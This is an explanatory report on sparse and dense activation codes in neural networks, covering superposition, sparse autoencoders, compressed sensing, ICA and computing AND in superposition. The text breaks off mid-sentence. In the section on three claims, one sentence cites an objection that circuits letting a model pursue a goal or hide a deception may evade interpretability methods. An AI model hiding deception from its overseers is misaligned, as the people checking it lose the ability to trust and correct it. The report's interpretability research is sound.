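# Dense and sparse activation codes: which can be interpreted, and whether sparsity is evidence of logic-like computation

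## What are dense and sparse codes, and what is in dispute?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds the products and a constant, and applies a simple function to the total. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the neuron's activation, and the neuron is active if its activation is not zero. A training algorithm, rather than a person, sets the weights, adjusting billions of them in a large model until the outputs are good enough. The finished network includes no description of what each neuron does.

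The activations of one layer are a list of numbers, one per unit, that changes with the input. The layer's code is the rule by which patterns in these numbers represent properties of the input. A property that the network represents is called a feature, such as the presence of a dog's head in a picture or the fact that a text is in French. In a sparse code, only a small fraction of the units is active on any one input, while in a dense code a large fraction is active on a typical input.

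A local code is the sparsest kind, with one unit for each thing represented. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) calls it easy to understand because the structure of the physical network "mirrors the structure of the knowledge it contains". Trained networks rarely have this structure. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, cites an attempt to have the language model GPT-4 explain the roughly 307,000 neurons of its much smaller predecessor GPT-2. Short explanations captured more than half of the variance in activation for only 5,203 of them, under 2%. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features, while a monosemantic neuron responds to only one.

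Much of mechanistic interpretability, the research that tries to work out how networks compute, has therefore looked for a sparser code underlying the neurons' activations. Researchers have not settled whether this search is necessary or what finding a sparse code would prove.

### Sixteen coloured shapes

Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, adapts a set of examples that the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe devised in 1989. Suppose there are sixteen objects, one for each combination of four colours and four shapes, and every neuron is either on or off.

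A local code uses sixteen neurons, one per coloured shape. That is a lot of neurons, but it makes the code very flexible. When a red circle and a blue square appear together, the two active neurons identify both objects unambiguously. A neuron in the next layer can only compare a weighted sum with a threshold, but that is enough to pick out any set of objects, such as black circles and white triangles but not black triangles or white circles. The code can, however, mislead an analyst who uses a probe, which is a simple classifier trained to read a property from activations. A probe for "red" would succeed by adding up the four neurons for red objects, yet Olah remarks that it hardly seems right to say this code has a "red" feature.

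The next code has four neurons for colour and four for shape, and each object turns on one of each. Thorpe called it semi-local; here it is called compositional, because independent features combine to represent an object. It needs eight neurons instead of sixteen, and a later layer can respond to anything red by reading a single neuron. However, thresholding a weighted sum can no longer select black circles and white triangles while rejecting black triangles and white circles. The weights for each accepted pair would have to add up to more than the threshold, and those for each rejected pair would not, but the two accepted pairs and the two rejected pairs have the same total because they contain the same four weights. The code is also ambiguous when two objects are shown at once, because a red circle with a blue square activates exactly the same neurons as a red square with a blue circle.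 Bau's course notes, *Geometry of Distributed Representations* (2024), trace this problem to Hinton and his co-authors, who met it when they tried to encode two points on a plane and lost track of which *x* belonged with which *y*.

A dense code can represent far more unrelated objects than it has neurons, because every on-off pattern can stand for a different object. Four neurons, for example, have sixteen patterns. But if 0011 means a red circle and 0101 a blue square, showing both turns on 0111, which already means something else. A weighted sum of the neurons' activations cannot in general pick out a colour or a shape. The code also has no pattern left for something in between, such as a purple square with rounded corners.

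| Code | Neurons | Active on one object | Two objects at once | Selecting one colour by a weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 16 | 1 | Unambiguous | Possible |
| Compositional | 8 | 2 | Colours and shapes can pair up wrongly | Possible |
| Dense | 4 | 0 to 4, on average 2 | Can look like a third object | Usually impossible |

Olah argues that placing these codes on a single scale from local to distributed mixes two different strategies. The eight-neuron code saves neurons by composition, while the four-neuron code does so by superposition, which means representing more features than there are dimensions. The features of the four-neuron code are again whole coloured shapes, rather than separate colours and shapes.

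Composition and superposition use the same limited set of activation patterns. A layer of *m* on-off neurons has 2<sup>m</sup> patterns. If *n* features can occur in any combination, they need 2<sup>n</sup> patterns, so *n* cannot exceed *m*. If the features never occur together, the layer can represent up to 2<sup>m</sup> of them, although a later layer then needs a nonlinear step to recover them. On Olah's account, composition lets a distributed code generalise to new combinations, superposition lets it represent more features than it has neurons, and more of one means less of the other. People sometimes credit distributed codes with both benefits at once, without noting this tradeoff.

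Mixtures are possible when only a few features occur on any one input. Most combinations of features then never occur, so the network can store further features in their place. Thorpe's remaining code works this way. Joint activity in neurons A and B represents green, joint activity in D and E represents square, and no neuron has a clear meaning of its own.

### Sparse in what sense?

Sparsity can be expressed as *k* active units out of *n*. Bricken (2025), in *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks*, uses the word in this sense for both brains and AI systems. The codes for the coloured shapes have 1 of 16, 2 of 8 and, on average, 2 of 4 units active. Much sparser codes are feasible. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small language model in which each layer of ordinary neurons has 8,192 units. A gate sets all but the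 8 largest activations in each of these layers to zero, so about one unit in a thousand is active.

The number of active neurons means little unless the inputs are also stated. Spratling and Johnson (2004), in *Neural Coding Strategies and Mechanisms of Competition*, imagine a network with one neuron per letter of the alphabet. One letter activates one neuron, which looks like a local code, but showing two letters at once activates two neurons, which makes the same network's code distributed by the usual definition. In another of their examples, two neurons with identical weights always fire together, which can be counted as a distributed code or as a local code with a spare neuron. Spratling (2005), in *Local versus distributed*, called the two terms a poor description of coding strategies. For this report, it is enough to give *k* and *n* as averages over a stated set of inputs.

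A more serious confusion arises because "sparse" can refer to few nonzero weights as well as few active units. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models trained with most of their weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. Neither kind of sparsity implies the other. A mixture-of-experts model runs only some of its blocks on each input, so many of its units are inactive even though nearly all of its weights are nonzero. A network with few connections could still have most of its neurons active most of the time.

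"Sparse" can also describe a circuit, a subset of units and connections said to produce a given behaviour. Researchers test that claim by ablation: they replace a unit's activation with zero, or with its average value, and see what changes. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes a circuit in a weight-sparse model that closes a string of Python code with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit uses two ordinary neurons and a handful of other channels. It still does the task when the researchers remove the rest of the model, and the model fails when they delete the circuit's few connections. A network with dense activity may also contain small circuits, because a circuit's size measures how much of the network one task needs rather than how many units are active on an average input.

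### The same activations in other axes

Even the plain count of active units depends on the basis, the set of axes in which one writes the activations down. Take two features, with strengths *f*<sub>1</sub> and *f*<sub>2</sub>, and give each its own neuron. An input with only the feature *f*<sub>1</sub> produces the activations (1, 0), one active unit out of two. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees, so that the two numbers become

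(*f*<sub>1</sub> − *f*<sub>2</sub>)/√2 and (*f*<sub>1</sub> + *f*<sub>2</sub>)/√2.

The same input now produces activations of (0.71, 0.71), and an input with only *f*<sub>2</sub> produces (−0.71, 0.71). Both units are active on both inputs, so both are now polysemantic. An input with both features activated two units before the rotation and activates only one after it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this rotation to show that polysemantic neurons do not imply superposition. The two feature directions are still at right angles, and rotating back recovers the original activations.

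*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes layers with a privileged basis, where the architecture makes some axes special, from layers without one, where the choice of axes is arbitrary. Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words inside a language model, have no privileged basis, because one can apply an invertible transformation to them, undo it in the weights that follow, and get an identical model. This doesn't work after a ReLU, which acts on each neuron separately and would turn the −0.71 above into zero. A count of active neurons after a ReLU therefore describes the network itself, while a count of nonzero entries in a word embedding mostly reflects an arbitrary choice of axes. Elhage and colleagues add that a privileged basis encourages features to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee that they will.

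With superposition, no rotation can give each feature its own neuron. Suppose three arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart, each stand for a feature. If only one feature is present, at strength 1, a readout along its own arrow gives 1 and a readout along each of the others gives −½. The −½ is interference, an error in reading one feature caused by others whose directions overlap with it. A ReLU sets the negative readouts to zero, so all three features are recovered exactly. But if all three are present at equal strength, the arrows cancel and the activations are the same as for an empty input. The scheme works as long as features are rare enough that they seldom occur together. Elhage and colleagues saw small networks learn such arrangements in training. When a network had to store five features in two dimensions and the features were present most of the time, it kept only the two most important.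 When the features were rare, it stored more of them, in overlapping directions. Sparse features in the data can therefore be represented by quite dense neuron activations, with individual neurons responding to several features.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo the tangle by supplying more axes than the layer has neurons. It is a small network trained to rewrite an activation vector **x** as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

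**x̂** = W<sub>dec</sub> TopK(W<sub>enc</sub> **x** + **b**<sub>enc</sub>) + **b**<sub>dec</sub>.

The encoder W<sub>enc</sub> gives every dictionary entry, or latent, a score. TopK keeps the *k* largest scores and sets the others to zero, and the decoder W<sub>dec</sub> adds up the corresponding directions. Some SAEs use a penalty during training instead of TopK. A transcoder has the same form but predicts a layer's output from the layer's input, so it stands in for the layer's computation as well as its result. In both cases the analyst imposes the sparsity, so separate evidence is needed to show whether the latents belong to the network. It may also be unnecessary to replace the neurons with latents. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the ordinary neurons of language models are as sparse a feature basis as SAEs.

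### Three claims

The debate about sparsity tends to run together three claims of very different strength.

The most modest claim is that sparse codes are easier to describe. An analyst can account for one input by naming only the few active units, and each unit has a better chance of meaning one thing. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) builds a programme on this idea, using sparse coding to extract interpretable features from superposed ones. But a sparser code can take longer to describe in full. In the coloured-shapes example, the local code is the sparsest of the three, yet its full description has sixteen entries, compared with eight for the compositional code. Olah argues that interpretability has a chance because composition lets one understand exponentially many combinations through a modest list of parts. Ease of description also depends on the describer's vocabulary. A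 commenter on *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* imagines a researcher who knows little thermodynamics and finds a direction that tracks entropy. Its value rises when things get warmer and also when two gases mix, so the researcher labels it polysemantic.

A stronger claim is that interpretation requires sparsity, so that nobody could find a short description of a dense code. Few people defend this outright, but several methods rely on something like it. *Interpreting language model parameters* presents a technique that splits a network's weights into simple components, only a small fraction of which are needed to account for the network's behaviour on any given input. One reader objected that the circuits most worth understanding, such as those that would let a model pursue a goal or hide a deception, may be in use much of the time. If so, a method that looks for rarely used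 parts might handle them badly. I don't think argument can settle the objection, because it depends on how such circuits work.

The strongest claim is that sparsity shows that a network is computing something like logic. This report calls a computation *logic-like* if it can be stated as a short formula of true-or-false variables joined by AND, OR and NOT, with each variable matched to something in the network. The formula has to be short because any rule about on-off inputs can be written as a long formula that lists every case. If the variables didn't match anything in the network, the formula would describe what the network computes but not how.

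A computation is *describable* if it has a logical, algebraic or geometric description that is much shorter than the list of weights and still predicts both the network's behaviour and the effects of interventions on it. This is a high standard of evidence, roughly equivalent to the top level of the six-level scale that Shi and colleagues use to grade claims about features. At that level, an account has to predict the results of changes it was not fitted to.

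Logic-like computations are one kind of describable computation, and multiplication shows that there are others. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* considers a one-layer ReLU network that multiplies two numbers by way of the identity

*xy* = (*x* + *y*)²/4 − (*x* − *y*)²/4,

approximating each square with straight pieces. A researcher who varies one input at a time will find neurons that fire when *x* is large or when *y* is large, and may well call them polysemantic. Nothing is in superposition, though, and one line of algebra describes the whole network. One could also write multiplication as a circuit of logic gates acting on binary digits, but no digit in that circuit would match anything in this network.

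The claim that sparsity is evidence of logic-like computation is appealing partly because of a conjecture by Elhage and colleagues that the networks we observe are "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks". Even if the conjecture is right, it describes how many units are active in the larger network, not what those units do with their inputs. A supermarket bill is sparse, since it lists a few products out of thousands, but its total is calculated by multiplication and addition. Logic can also occur without sparsity. The small trained network in *Compressed Computation* (2025) computes the AND of pairs of inputs with a circuit in which every neuron contributes to every output.

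## Why can a sparse code have a shorter description?

A sparse code can have a shorter description because it allows fewer patterns. Twenty on-off units have 2<sup>20</sup> = 1,048,576 possible patterns. If at most two units can be active at once, only 211 remain: one with no active units, 20 with one and 190 with two. An analyst who knows this limit can specify a pattern in just under 8 bits instead of 20, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.

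The saving is larger in larger layers. An arbitrary pattern over 1,000 units takes 1,000 bits to describe. If exactly 10 units are active, the analyst can list them instead. Each name takes about 10 bits, so the list takes about 100, and ignoring the order of the names removes about 22. This leaves about 78 bits, the base-2 logarithm of the number of ways to choose 10 units from 1,000. With 500 active units, the same calculation gives 995 bits, so knowing the number of active units saves almost nothing. *Sparse coding* (Foldiak and Endres, 2008), an encyclopedia article on neural codes, likewise notes that storing only the identities of the active units gives a short description on average.

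The two codes in this comparison do not represent the same number of things. A layer with at most two active units needs 1,448 units to give 1,048,576 things a pattern each, whereas a dense code needs only 20. Identifying one of those things still takes 20 bits, because no code can identify one of that many equally likely things in fewer. The description of a sparse pattern is short relative to the number of units, because the layer leaves most of its possible patterns unused. It is shorter than the dense code's description only if some things are more common than others. Foldiak and Endres suggest giving the sparsest patterns to the most common things, as Morse code gives a single dot to the letter E.

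A sparse code usually needs more units than a dense one. The neuroscientist Horace Barlow did much to popularise the idea that brains compress their input, but in *Redundancy reduction revisited* (2001) he concluded that his original hypothesis had put too much weight on compression and on using few neurons. Sparsity helps an analyst because the description has fewer parts, such as the names of two active units instead of the settings of twenty units.

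### From patterns to formulas

Analysts usually want to describe properties as well as individual patterns. If we assign the sixteen four-bit patterns at random to the same sixteen coloured shapes, "red" corresponds to one of 1,820 possible sets of four patterns. The shortest formula that can pick out four patterns is an AND of two literals (units or their negations), such as "unit 1 is on AND unit 3 is off". There are six ways to choose the two units and four ways to set them, so only 24 of the 1,820 sets, or 1.3%, have a formula this short. All four colours have formulas this short in only about 1 in 88,000 random assignments.

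In bad cases the formula is no shorter than a list of the patterns. If the red patterns are 0000, 0011, 1100 and 1111, no two of them differ in just one bit, so each needs its own AND. Writing "red" as an OR of ANDs then takes four ANDs with four literals each.

If the first two bits encode colour and the last two encode shape, every colour and every shape is an AND of two literals, however the two-bit patterns are assigned. The average object still turns on two of the four units, so this code is as dense as the random one. The random code therefore lacks a short description because its codewords are assigned to objects arbitrarily, not because it is dense.

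Arbitrary assignment harms a sparse code in the same way. Suppose there are eight units and each object activates two of them, as in the compositional code, but the pairs are assigned at random from the 28 available. For a single unit to mean "red", the pairs of all four red objects must include it. This happens in 280 of the 20,475 possible sets of four pairs, or 1.4%, and even then the unit might also be active for a blue square. Foldiak and Endres note that random sparse patterns need not generalise sensibly, because similar items may get quite different patterns. They recommend a factorial code, which is in effect a compositional code whose features are statistically independent.

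Sparsity can shorten the formula that identifies a single activation pattern. If exactly 10 of 1,000 units are active on every input, an AND of those 10 units identifies the pattern, since no other allowed pattern includes all of them. If any pattern could occur, the formula would need all 1,000 literals. But to state a rule about red things in general, an analyst needs a short formula for a property, and whether one exists depends on how the code assigns units to properties.

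### How sparse should the description be?

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply this kind of counting to SAEs. They imagine sending a layer's activations to a friend in two parts: a list of the active latents for each input, and the dictionary that turns the list back into activations. By the principle of minimum description length, the best SAE is the one that needs the fewest bits among those that reconstruct the activations equally well. For each token, a word or piece of a word, the list costs at most about

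*L*<sub>0</sub>(*B* + log<sub>2</sub> *D*) bits,

where *L*<sub>0</sub> is the number of active latents, *B* the number of bits for the strength of each, and *D* the number of latents in the dictionary.

One publicly available SAE for GPT-2 has 25,000 latents, of which 65 are active on an average token. Listing the active latents and their strengths takes 1,405 bits, with 7 bits for each strength. Sending the layer's 768 activations directly takes 5,376 bits. At the other extreme, a dictionary could have a separate latent for every possible text of 128 tokens, so that only one latent was active at a time. Ayonrinde and colleagues calculate that this would take 13,993 bits, but they appear to have multiplied the 7 bits for the strength by the 1,999 bits for the latent's name. Their formula adds the two, which gives about 2,006 bits. The SAE's code is still the shortest, though by much less,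 and it has the advantage of being allowed some error. It explains 93% of the variance in the activations, while the other two codes are exact.

The extreme code fails mainly because of its dictionary, which these figures leave out. The SAE's dictionary has 25,000 directions of 768 numbers each, or 19.2 million numbers. At 8 bits per number, the saving of roughly 4,000 bits per token exceeds the size of the dictionary after about 39,000 tokens. The extreme code's dictionary has an entry for every possible text, so its savings would never exceed its size.

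A small experiment on handwritten digits shows the same tradeoff. Ayonrinde and colleagues trained SAEs of different sizes to reconstruct the images equally well. Small dictionaries with many active latents learned dots and fragments, while very large ones with few active latents learned nearly whole digits from the training set. A dictionary between these extremes gave the shortest description, and its latents looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. We can only judge by eye that strokes are the meaningful parts, but that judgement is hard to dispute.

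The example most relevant to logic has two on-off features, A and B. An SAE can learn one latent for each and activate both when both features are present, or it can learn three latents, for A without B, B without A, and A AND B. The three-latent dictionary always has fewer active latents on average, by the probability that A and B occur together, but its description is not always shorter. If A and B are independent and each occurs on 10% of inputs, the two-latent dictionary needs 0.938 bits per input and the three-latent one needs 0.954. If A and B always occur together, they need 0.938 and 0.469 bits, respectively. An SAE that rewards sparsity alone may therefore learn a latent for "A AND B" only because it lowers the count of active latents, even though the network never computes that AND.

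Ayonrinde and colleagues also require that an analyst can understand each latent separately and add up the explanations. Without this condition, a short list would be of little use, because 25,000 latents form about 312 million pairs, and any pair might need its own explanation.

A sparse code can also shorten the record of a network's activity without shortening the description of the network or its computation. The GPT-2 SAE has over 38 million weights, counting both its encoder and decoder, while each of GPT-2's twelve blocks has about 7 million. The SAE compresses what one layer does over many inputs, but it is several times larger than the block that produced the activations.

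### Recovering features from too few units

Sparsity can also help an analyst find features in activations that look jumbled, and this second benefit may matter more in practice. The relevant mathematics is compressed sensing, which studies how to recover a sparse list of numbers from fewer measurements than the list has entries.

Suppose a layer with *M* units stores *N* features by adding up their directions, so that its activations are **y** = Φ**z**, where **z** lists the strengths of the features and each column of Φ is the direction of one feature. If *N* is larger than *M*, infinitely many lists **z** produce the same **y**. But suppose at most *K* features are active. If two different lists of this kind produced the same **y**, their difference would have at most 2*K* nonzero entries, and Φ would map it to zero. This cannot happen if every set of 2*K* feature directions is linearly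 independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. The three arrows at 120 degrees meet this condition for *K* = 1 but not for *K* = 2.

The condition guarantees a unique answer but not a practical way to find it. *From superposition to sparse codes* uses the standard result that, with a suitable Φ, practical recovery succeeds with high probability if *M* exceeds a constant times *K* log(*N*/*K*). For the GPT-2 SAE, with 25,000 features and 65 active, *K* log(*N*/*K*) is about 390, which is below the layer's 768 units. With 200 active, it would be about 970, which is above 768. These comparisons are rough because they use natural logarithms and set the constant to one.

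The method of reading the features matters as much as the width of the layer. In Shi and colleagues' comparison, a single linear map that recovers every allowed combination of features needs a width that grows almost with the square of *K*, whereas a method that solves for the sparsest explanation of each input needs a width that grows roughly in proportion to *K*.

Their smallest example has two features in one dimension. Each feature is on with probability *p*, independently of the other, and the layer stores the single number *h* = *f*<sub>1</sub> − *f*<sub>2</sub>. One reader applies a ReLU to *h* to get the first feature and a ReLU to −*h* to get the second. It is right whenever at most one feature is present. When both are, they cancel, and the reader reports neither. It explains a fraction

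1 − *p*/(1 − *p*)

of each feature's variance, which is 0 when *p* is 50%, 89% when *p* is 10%, and 99% when *p* is 1%. The best linear reader explains exactly half at every value of *p*, because half of the variance in *h* comes from the other feature and rescaling *h* cannot remove it. A poor score from a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a feature is absent.

Sharing the dimension can also reduce the layer's error. If the layer stored the first feature perfectly and the second was always read as absent, the total expected squared error would be *p*. With sharing and the ReLU reader, the error is 2*p*<sup>2</sup>, which is smaller whenever each feature is present less than half the time.

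### Which axes are the right ones?

Compressed sensing assumes a known matrix Φ, but an analyst of a trained network has to work out both the feature directions and the sparse code from the activations.

The directions of some features cannot be identified, however much data there is. Suppose two independent features follow bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions with equal variance. A scatter plot of their values is a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation, so it could have come from any pair of perpendicular axes. If the features are sparse, the plot looks like a cross, with most points near the centre and the rest along two arms, one for each feature. Rotating the features rotates the cross, so their directions remain visible.

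An algorithm can find the feature directions by penalising spread-out activity. Suppose the penalty is the sum of the absolute values. An input with one feature at strength 1 then has a penalty of 1 if the axes line up with the features. If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, the same input has two entries of size 0.71 and a penalty of 1.41. Minimising the average penalty over many inputs therefore aligns the axes with the features. SAEs trained with such a penalty rely on the same effect.

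The idea came from research on vision. In 1972 Barlow proposed that individual neurons stand for discrete features, and that a sensory system represents a stimulus as completely as it can with as few active neurons as possible. In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, turned a version of this into an algorithm. They treated a patch of a photograph as a weighted sum of learned patterns, and chose the patterns and weights to minimise

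reconstruction error + λ Σ *S*(*a*<sub>*i*</sub>/σ),

where *a*<sub>*i*</sub> is the weight on pattern *i*, σ is a scaling constant, *S* is a cost such as the absolute value, and λ sets how much sparsity counts. After about 400,000 presentations of patches from ten outdoor photographs, most of the 192 patterns were short, oriented edges. They resembled the stimuli that drive simple cells in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process images.

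The standard alternative at the time, principal component analysis, finds perpendicular directions of greatest variance. It uses only correlations between pairs of pixels, so it works well on data that form a Gaussian cloud. On the photographs, it gave patterns spread over the whole patch. Olshausen and Field report that the patterns look the same even when the edges in the images are scrambled away, as long as the amounts of coarse and fine detail stay the same.

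Artificial images provide better evidence than photographs that sparsity identifies features, because their true components are known. Olshausen and Field built images from a few components at a time, including some with overlapping directions, and the algorithm recovered the components. Nobody has a list of true components to compare against for photographs or language models.

Olshausen and Field used sparsity as a means of making the weights statistically independent, so that each carried information the others did not. The entropy of a set of weights, the average number of bits needed to specify them, is at most the sum of their individual entropies, and the gap between the two measures how much the weights depend on one another. If a code preserves the total information, lowering the sum of the individual entropies narrows the gap. Barlow called the goal a minimum-entropy code, and a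 sparse code is one way to approach it. In the experiment, the average entropy of a weight fell from 4.6 to 4.0 bits. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) later examined codes with more patterns than the input has effective dimensions, an arrangement SAEs now use.

### A three-step argument and its gap

*From superposition to sparse codes*, by David Klindt and his co-authors, combines these ideas to argue that training makes the activations a linear function of the true features, that sparse coding undoes this function, and that interpretability tests confirm the result.

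The first step uses a theorem by Reizinger and colleagues. It assumes that a hidden process generates data from underlying variables, such as an image from an object's identity and position. A network then turns the data into activations, and a linear classifier is applied to the activations. If the network and classifier reach the best possible value of the usual training objective, the activations are a linear function of the underlying variables, even though the hidden process and the network are each highly nonlinear. Klindt and his co-authors illustrate this with pictures of an elephant, a pink ball, and the two together. In an image-recognition network, the sum of the activations for the first two pictures is close to the activations for the third. The same held on average for ten more examples, but it did not hold for the raw pixels.

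The second step is compressed sensing. If few underlying variables are active at once and the layer is wide enough, sparse coding should recover them, up to their order and scale. However, finding the best sparse explanation of even one input is computationally hard, and an SAE doesn't search for it. Its encoder computes every latent's score in a single pass, whereas proper sparse coding scores overlapping latents jointly, so that a higher score for one can lower another's. O'Neill and colleagues proved that a single-pass encoder prevents optimal recovery, and found that more powerful encoders recovered more. The training objective can also limit recovery. According to Shi and colleagues, Cui and colleagues analyzed cases where the best possible SAE can be calculated exactly, and found that it matched the true features only when those features were extremely sparse.

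Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so the third step assumes that true features are easier to interpret than mixtures of them. One test takes the words that activate a unit most, adds a word that doesn't belong, and asks people to find it, as in "one, two, three, elephant". Faruqui and colleagues found that people chose correctly 57% of the time for ordinary word embeddings and 71% for sparse versions of them. Murphy and colleagues found a larger gain, from 46% with a standard dense method to 92% with a sparse one. These results are good evidence that sparse codes are easier to understand, but a code could pass the test without matching anything the network uses. The right answer can also depend on context. In "apple, orange, android", the odd one out is android if the topic is fruit and orange if it is operating systems.

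The weakest point is the link between the first two steps. The theorem assumes that the layer has exactly as many underlying variables as dimensions, and that the variables are dense and lie on the surface of a sphere. But sparse coding is useful because features are sparse and outnumber the dimensions. The paper acknowledges both mismatches and suggests that related theorems might extend to this case. Until one does, the first step gives some reason to expect linear representations in general, but does not prove that they exist in the setting the second step needs.

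### Independent features that are not sparse

If the aim is independence, we should be able to find independent features that are active most of the time. Independent component analysis (ICA) can do this under the right conditions. It first whitens the data, which means rescaling it so that every direction has the same variance and no two directions are correlated. It then rotates the axes until the distribution of values along each one is as far from Gaussian as possible.

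This works because mixing independent quantities makes them look more Gaussian. One way to measure the effect is excess kurtosis, which is zero for a Gaussian, positive for a distribution with heavy tails and negative for one with light tails. If two independent features have equal variance and the same excess kurtosis κ, an axis at an angle θ to the first feature has excess kurtosis

κ(cos<sup>4</sup>θ + sin<sup>4</sup>θ).

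This equals κ along either feature and κ/2 halfway between them. If κ is not zero, the distribution is least Gaussian along the feature axes, whether its tails are heavy or light.

| Distribution of each feature | Usually nonzero? | Excess kurtosis on its own axis | On an axis halfway between two features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Any value from −1 to 1, equally likely | Yes | −1.2 | −0.6 |
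| On or off, equally likely | Half the time | −2 | −1 |
| Present on 5% of inputs, with Gaussian strength | No | 57 | 28.5 |

The middle two rows describe dense features that ICA can separate. The third row applies to the code with two bits for colour and two for shape. If all sixteen objects are equally common, its four bits are independent and each is on half the time. Even if a network stored these bits along rotated axes, so that every unit mixed colour with shape, ICA could recover them up to order and sign, and "red" would again be an AND of two literals. Sparsity is therefore only one way to make features identifiable. Independent features can also be identified when they are dense, if the space has enough dimensions and their distributions are not Gaussian.

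*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that classical ICA assumes as many features as dimensions, which superposition violates, and that the features of a real network may not be independent. The first problem may be less serious for dense features. Shi and colleagues describe a simplified model by Scherlis and colleagues in which a layer has to store independent features of varying importance. In this model, features with heavier tails than a Gaussian can end up sharing dimensions, while each lighter-tailed feature gets either a whole dimension or none. If trained networks behaved like this, superposition would mostly affect the sparse features, and the dense, light-tailed ones would be stored in a way that suits ICA. However, the result depends on the model's loss function and may not carry over to language models.

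On natural images, searching for sparse patterns and searching for independent ones give similar results. Foldiak and Endres note that the two methods are formally equivalent under certain conditions. *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs* (2025) shows that independent component analysis (ICA) on image patches finds filters similar to those in the first layer of a deep image-recognition network. During training, the network's filters form just as it begins to pick out non-Gaussian directions.

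Early attempts to use ICA on language models found no improvement over SAEs. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) attribute this to the software. Language-model activations include a few enormous values, and standard ICA programs often fail to converge. With a million activations from each of twelve layers of GPT-2, a standard approach gave usable results for two layers, and Liu and Han's modified version gave them for ten. Across three small language models, classifiers limited to a few ICA directions did about as well as those limited to a few SAE latents. ICA did better than publicly available SAEs at disrupting one concept while sparing others when they removed a small or medium number of directions.

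This supports using non-Gaussianity to find interpretable directions, but it is a poor test of whether dense features can be found this way. Liu and Han chose ICA because they expected interpretable directions to respond strongly to only a few tokens, which produces heavy tails. They also found that the directions in public SAEs are much less Gaussian than random ones, so ICA and SAEs may be finding many of the same sparse features. However, an ICA direction often responds strongly to a set of tokens related to a concept, while an SAE latent more often responds to isolated tokens.

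## How can neurons that share features compute AND, and why does it take sparsity?

A single neuron can compute the AND of two on-off features. If *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> are each 0 or 1, then

ReLU(*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> − 1)

equals 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise. NOT is ReLU(1 − *x*). The neuron ReLU(1 − *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>) is active only when both features are absent, so subtracting its output from 1 gives OR. The idea goes back to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts modelled a nerve cell as a device that fires when enough of its inputs are active. They showed that networks of such cells can carry out any formula made of AND, OR and NOT.

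AND is the only one of the three that needs its own neuron. Once a layer provides two features and their AND, the next layer can compute every other function of the pair as a weighted sum. OR is *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> − AND, "exactly one of the two" is *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> − 2 AND, and "the first without the second" is *x*<sub>1</sub> − AND. How much logic a layer can do therefore depends on how many ANDs it can provide.

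With one neuron per pair, computing the AND of every pair of 1,000 features takes 499,500 neurons. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) calls the task of computing all these ANDs at once Universal-AND, and shows that far fewer neurons can do it if few features are active at a time.

### Sharing neurons between pairs

In their construction, each neuron reads a random subset of the features with weight 1 and has a bias of −1. Its output is the number of active features in its subset minus one, or zero if none are active. One neuron's output is not enough to tell which of its features are active, so the AND of features A and B is read from the average output of all the neurons whose subsets include both.

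If A and B are both active, every one of these neurons outputs at least 1. If only A is active, a neuron fires only when another active feature is in its subset. If neither is active, it fires only when at least two other active features are in its subset. These false activations occur in different neurons on different inputs, so the average output stays low as long as they are rare.

Suppose there are 1,000 features and 20,000 neurons, and each neuron connects to each feature with probability 0.05. An average neuron connects to 50 features, which form about 1,250 pairs, so it is polysemantic. About 20,000 × 0.05<sup>2</sup> = 50 neurons connect to both features in any given pair.

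If A is active and B is not, the contribution from A cancels the bias in each of the 50 neurons, so each neuron outputs the number of other active features in its subset. With *K* active features, this averages 0.05(*K* − 1). The false reading is about 0.10 when *K* is 3. When *K* is 30, it is about 1.45, which is higher than the correct value of 1 when A and B are both active.

| Active members of the pair | Correct value | Average reading, 3 features active | Average reading, 30 features active |
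|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1.05 | 2.40 |
| One | 0 | 0.10 | 1.45 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.01 | 0.71 |

With three active features, a threshold of one half separates the pairs whose features are both active from the rest, and 20,000 neurons replace the 499,500 needed with one neuron per pair. About 0.7% of the neurons fire when three features are active and about 45% when thirty are, so the neurons' own code changes from sparse to dense.

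Raising the next layer's threshold would not fully solve the problem. If exactly 30 features were active on every input, a threshold halfway between 1.45 and 2.40 would get most pairs right. But readings scatter around their averages, and 29,100 pairs have one active member while only 435 have two, so about a hundred false pairs would cross the threshold. With exactly 100 active features and a threshold halfway between the new averages, false ANDs would outnumber true ones. If the number of active features varies, no fixed threshold works, because a false pair reads 1.45 on an input with many active features and a true pair reads 1.05 on an input with few.

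Smaller subsets would reduce the accidents, but at a price. To bring the false reading back to 0.10 with 30 active features, the connection probability has to fall to about 0.0034. Keeping 50 neurons for each pair then takes 4.2 million neurons, eight times as many as giving every pair its own. In general, for *n* neurons per pair and an average false reading of ε, the layer needs about

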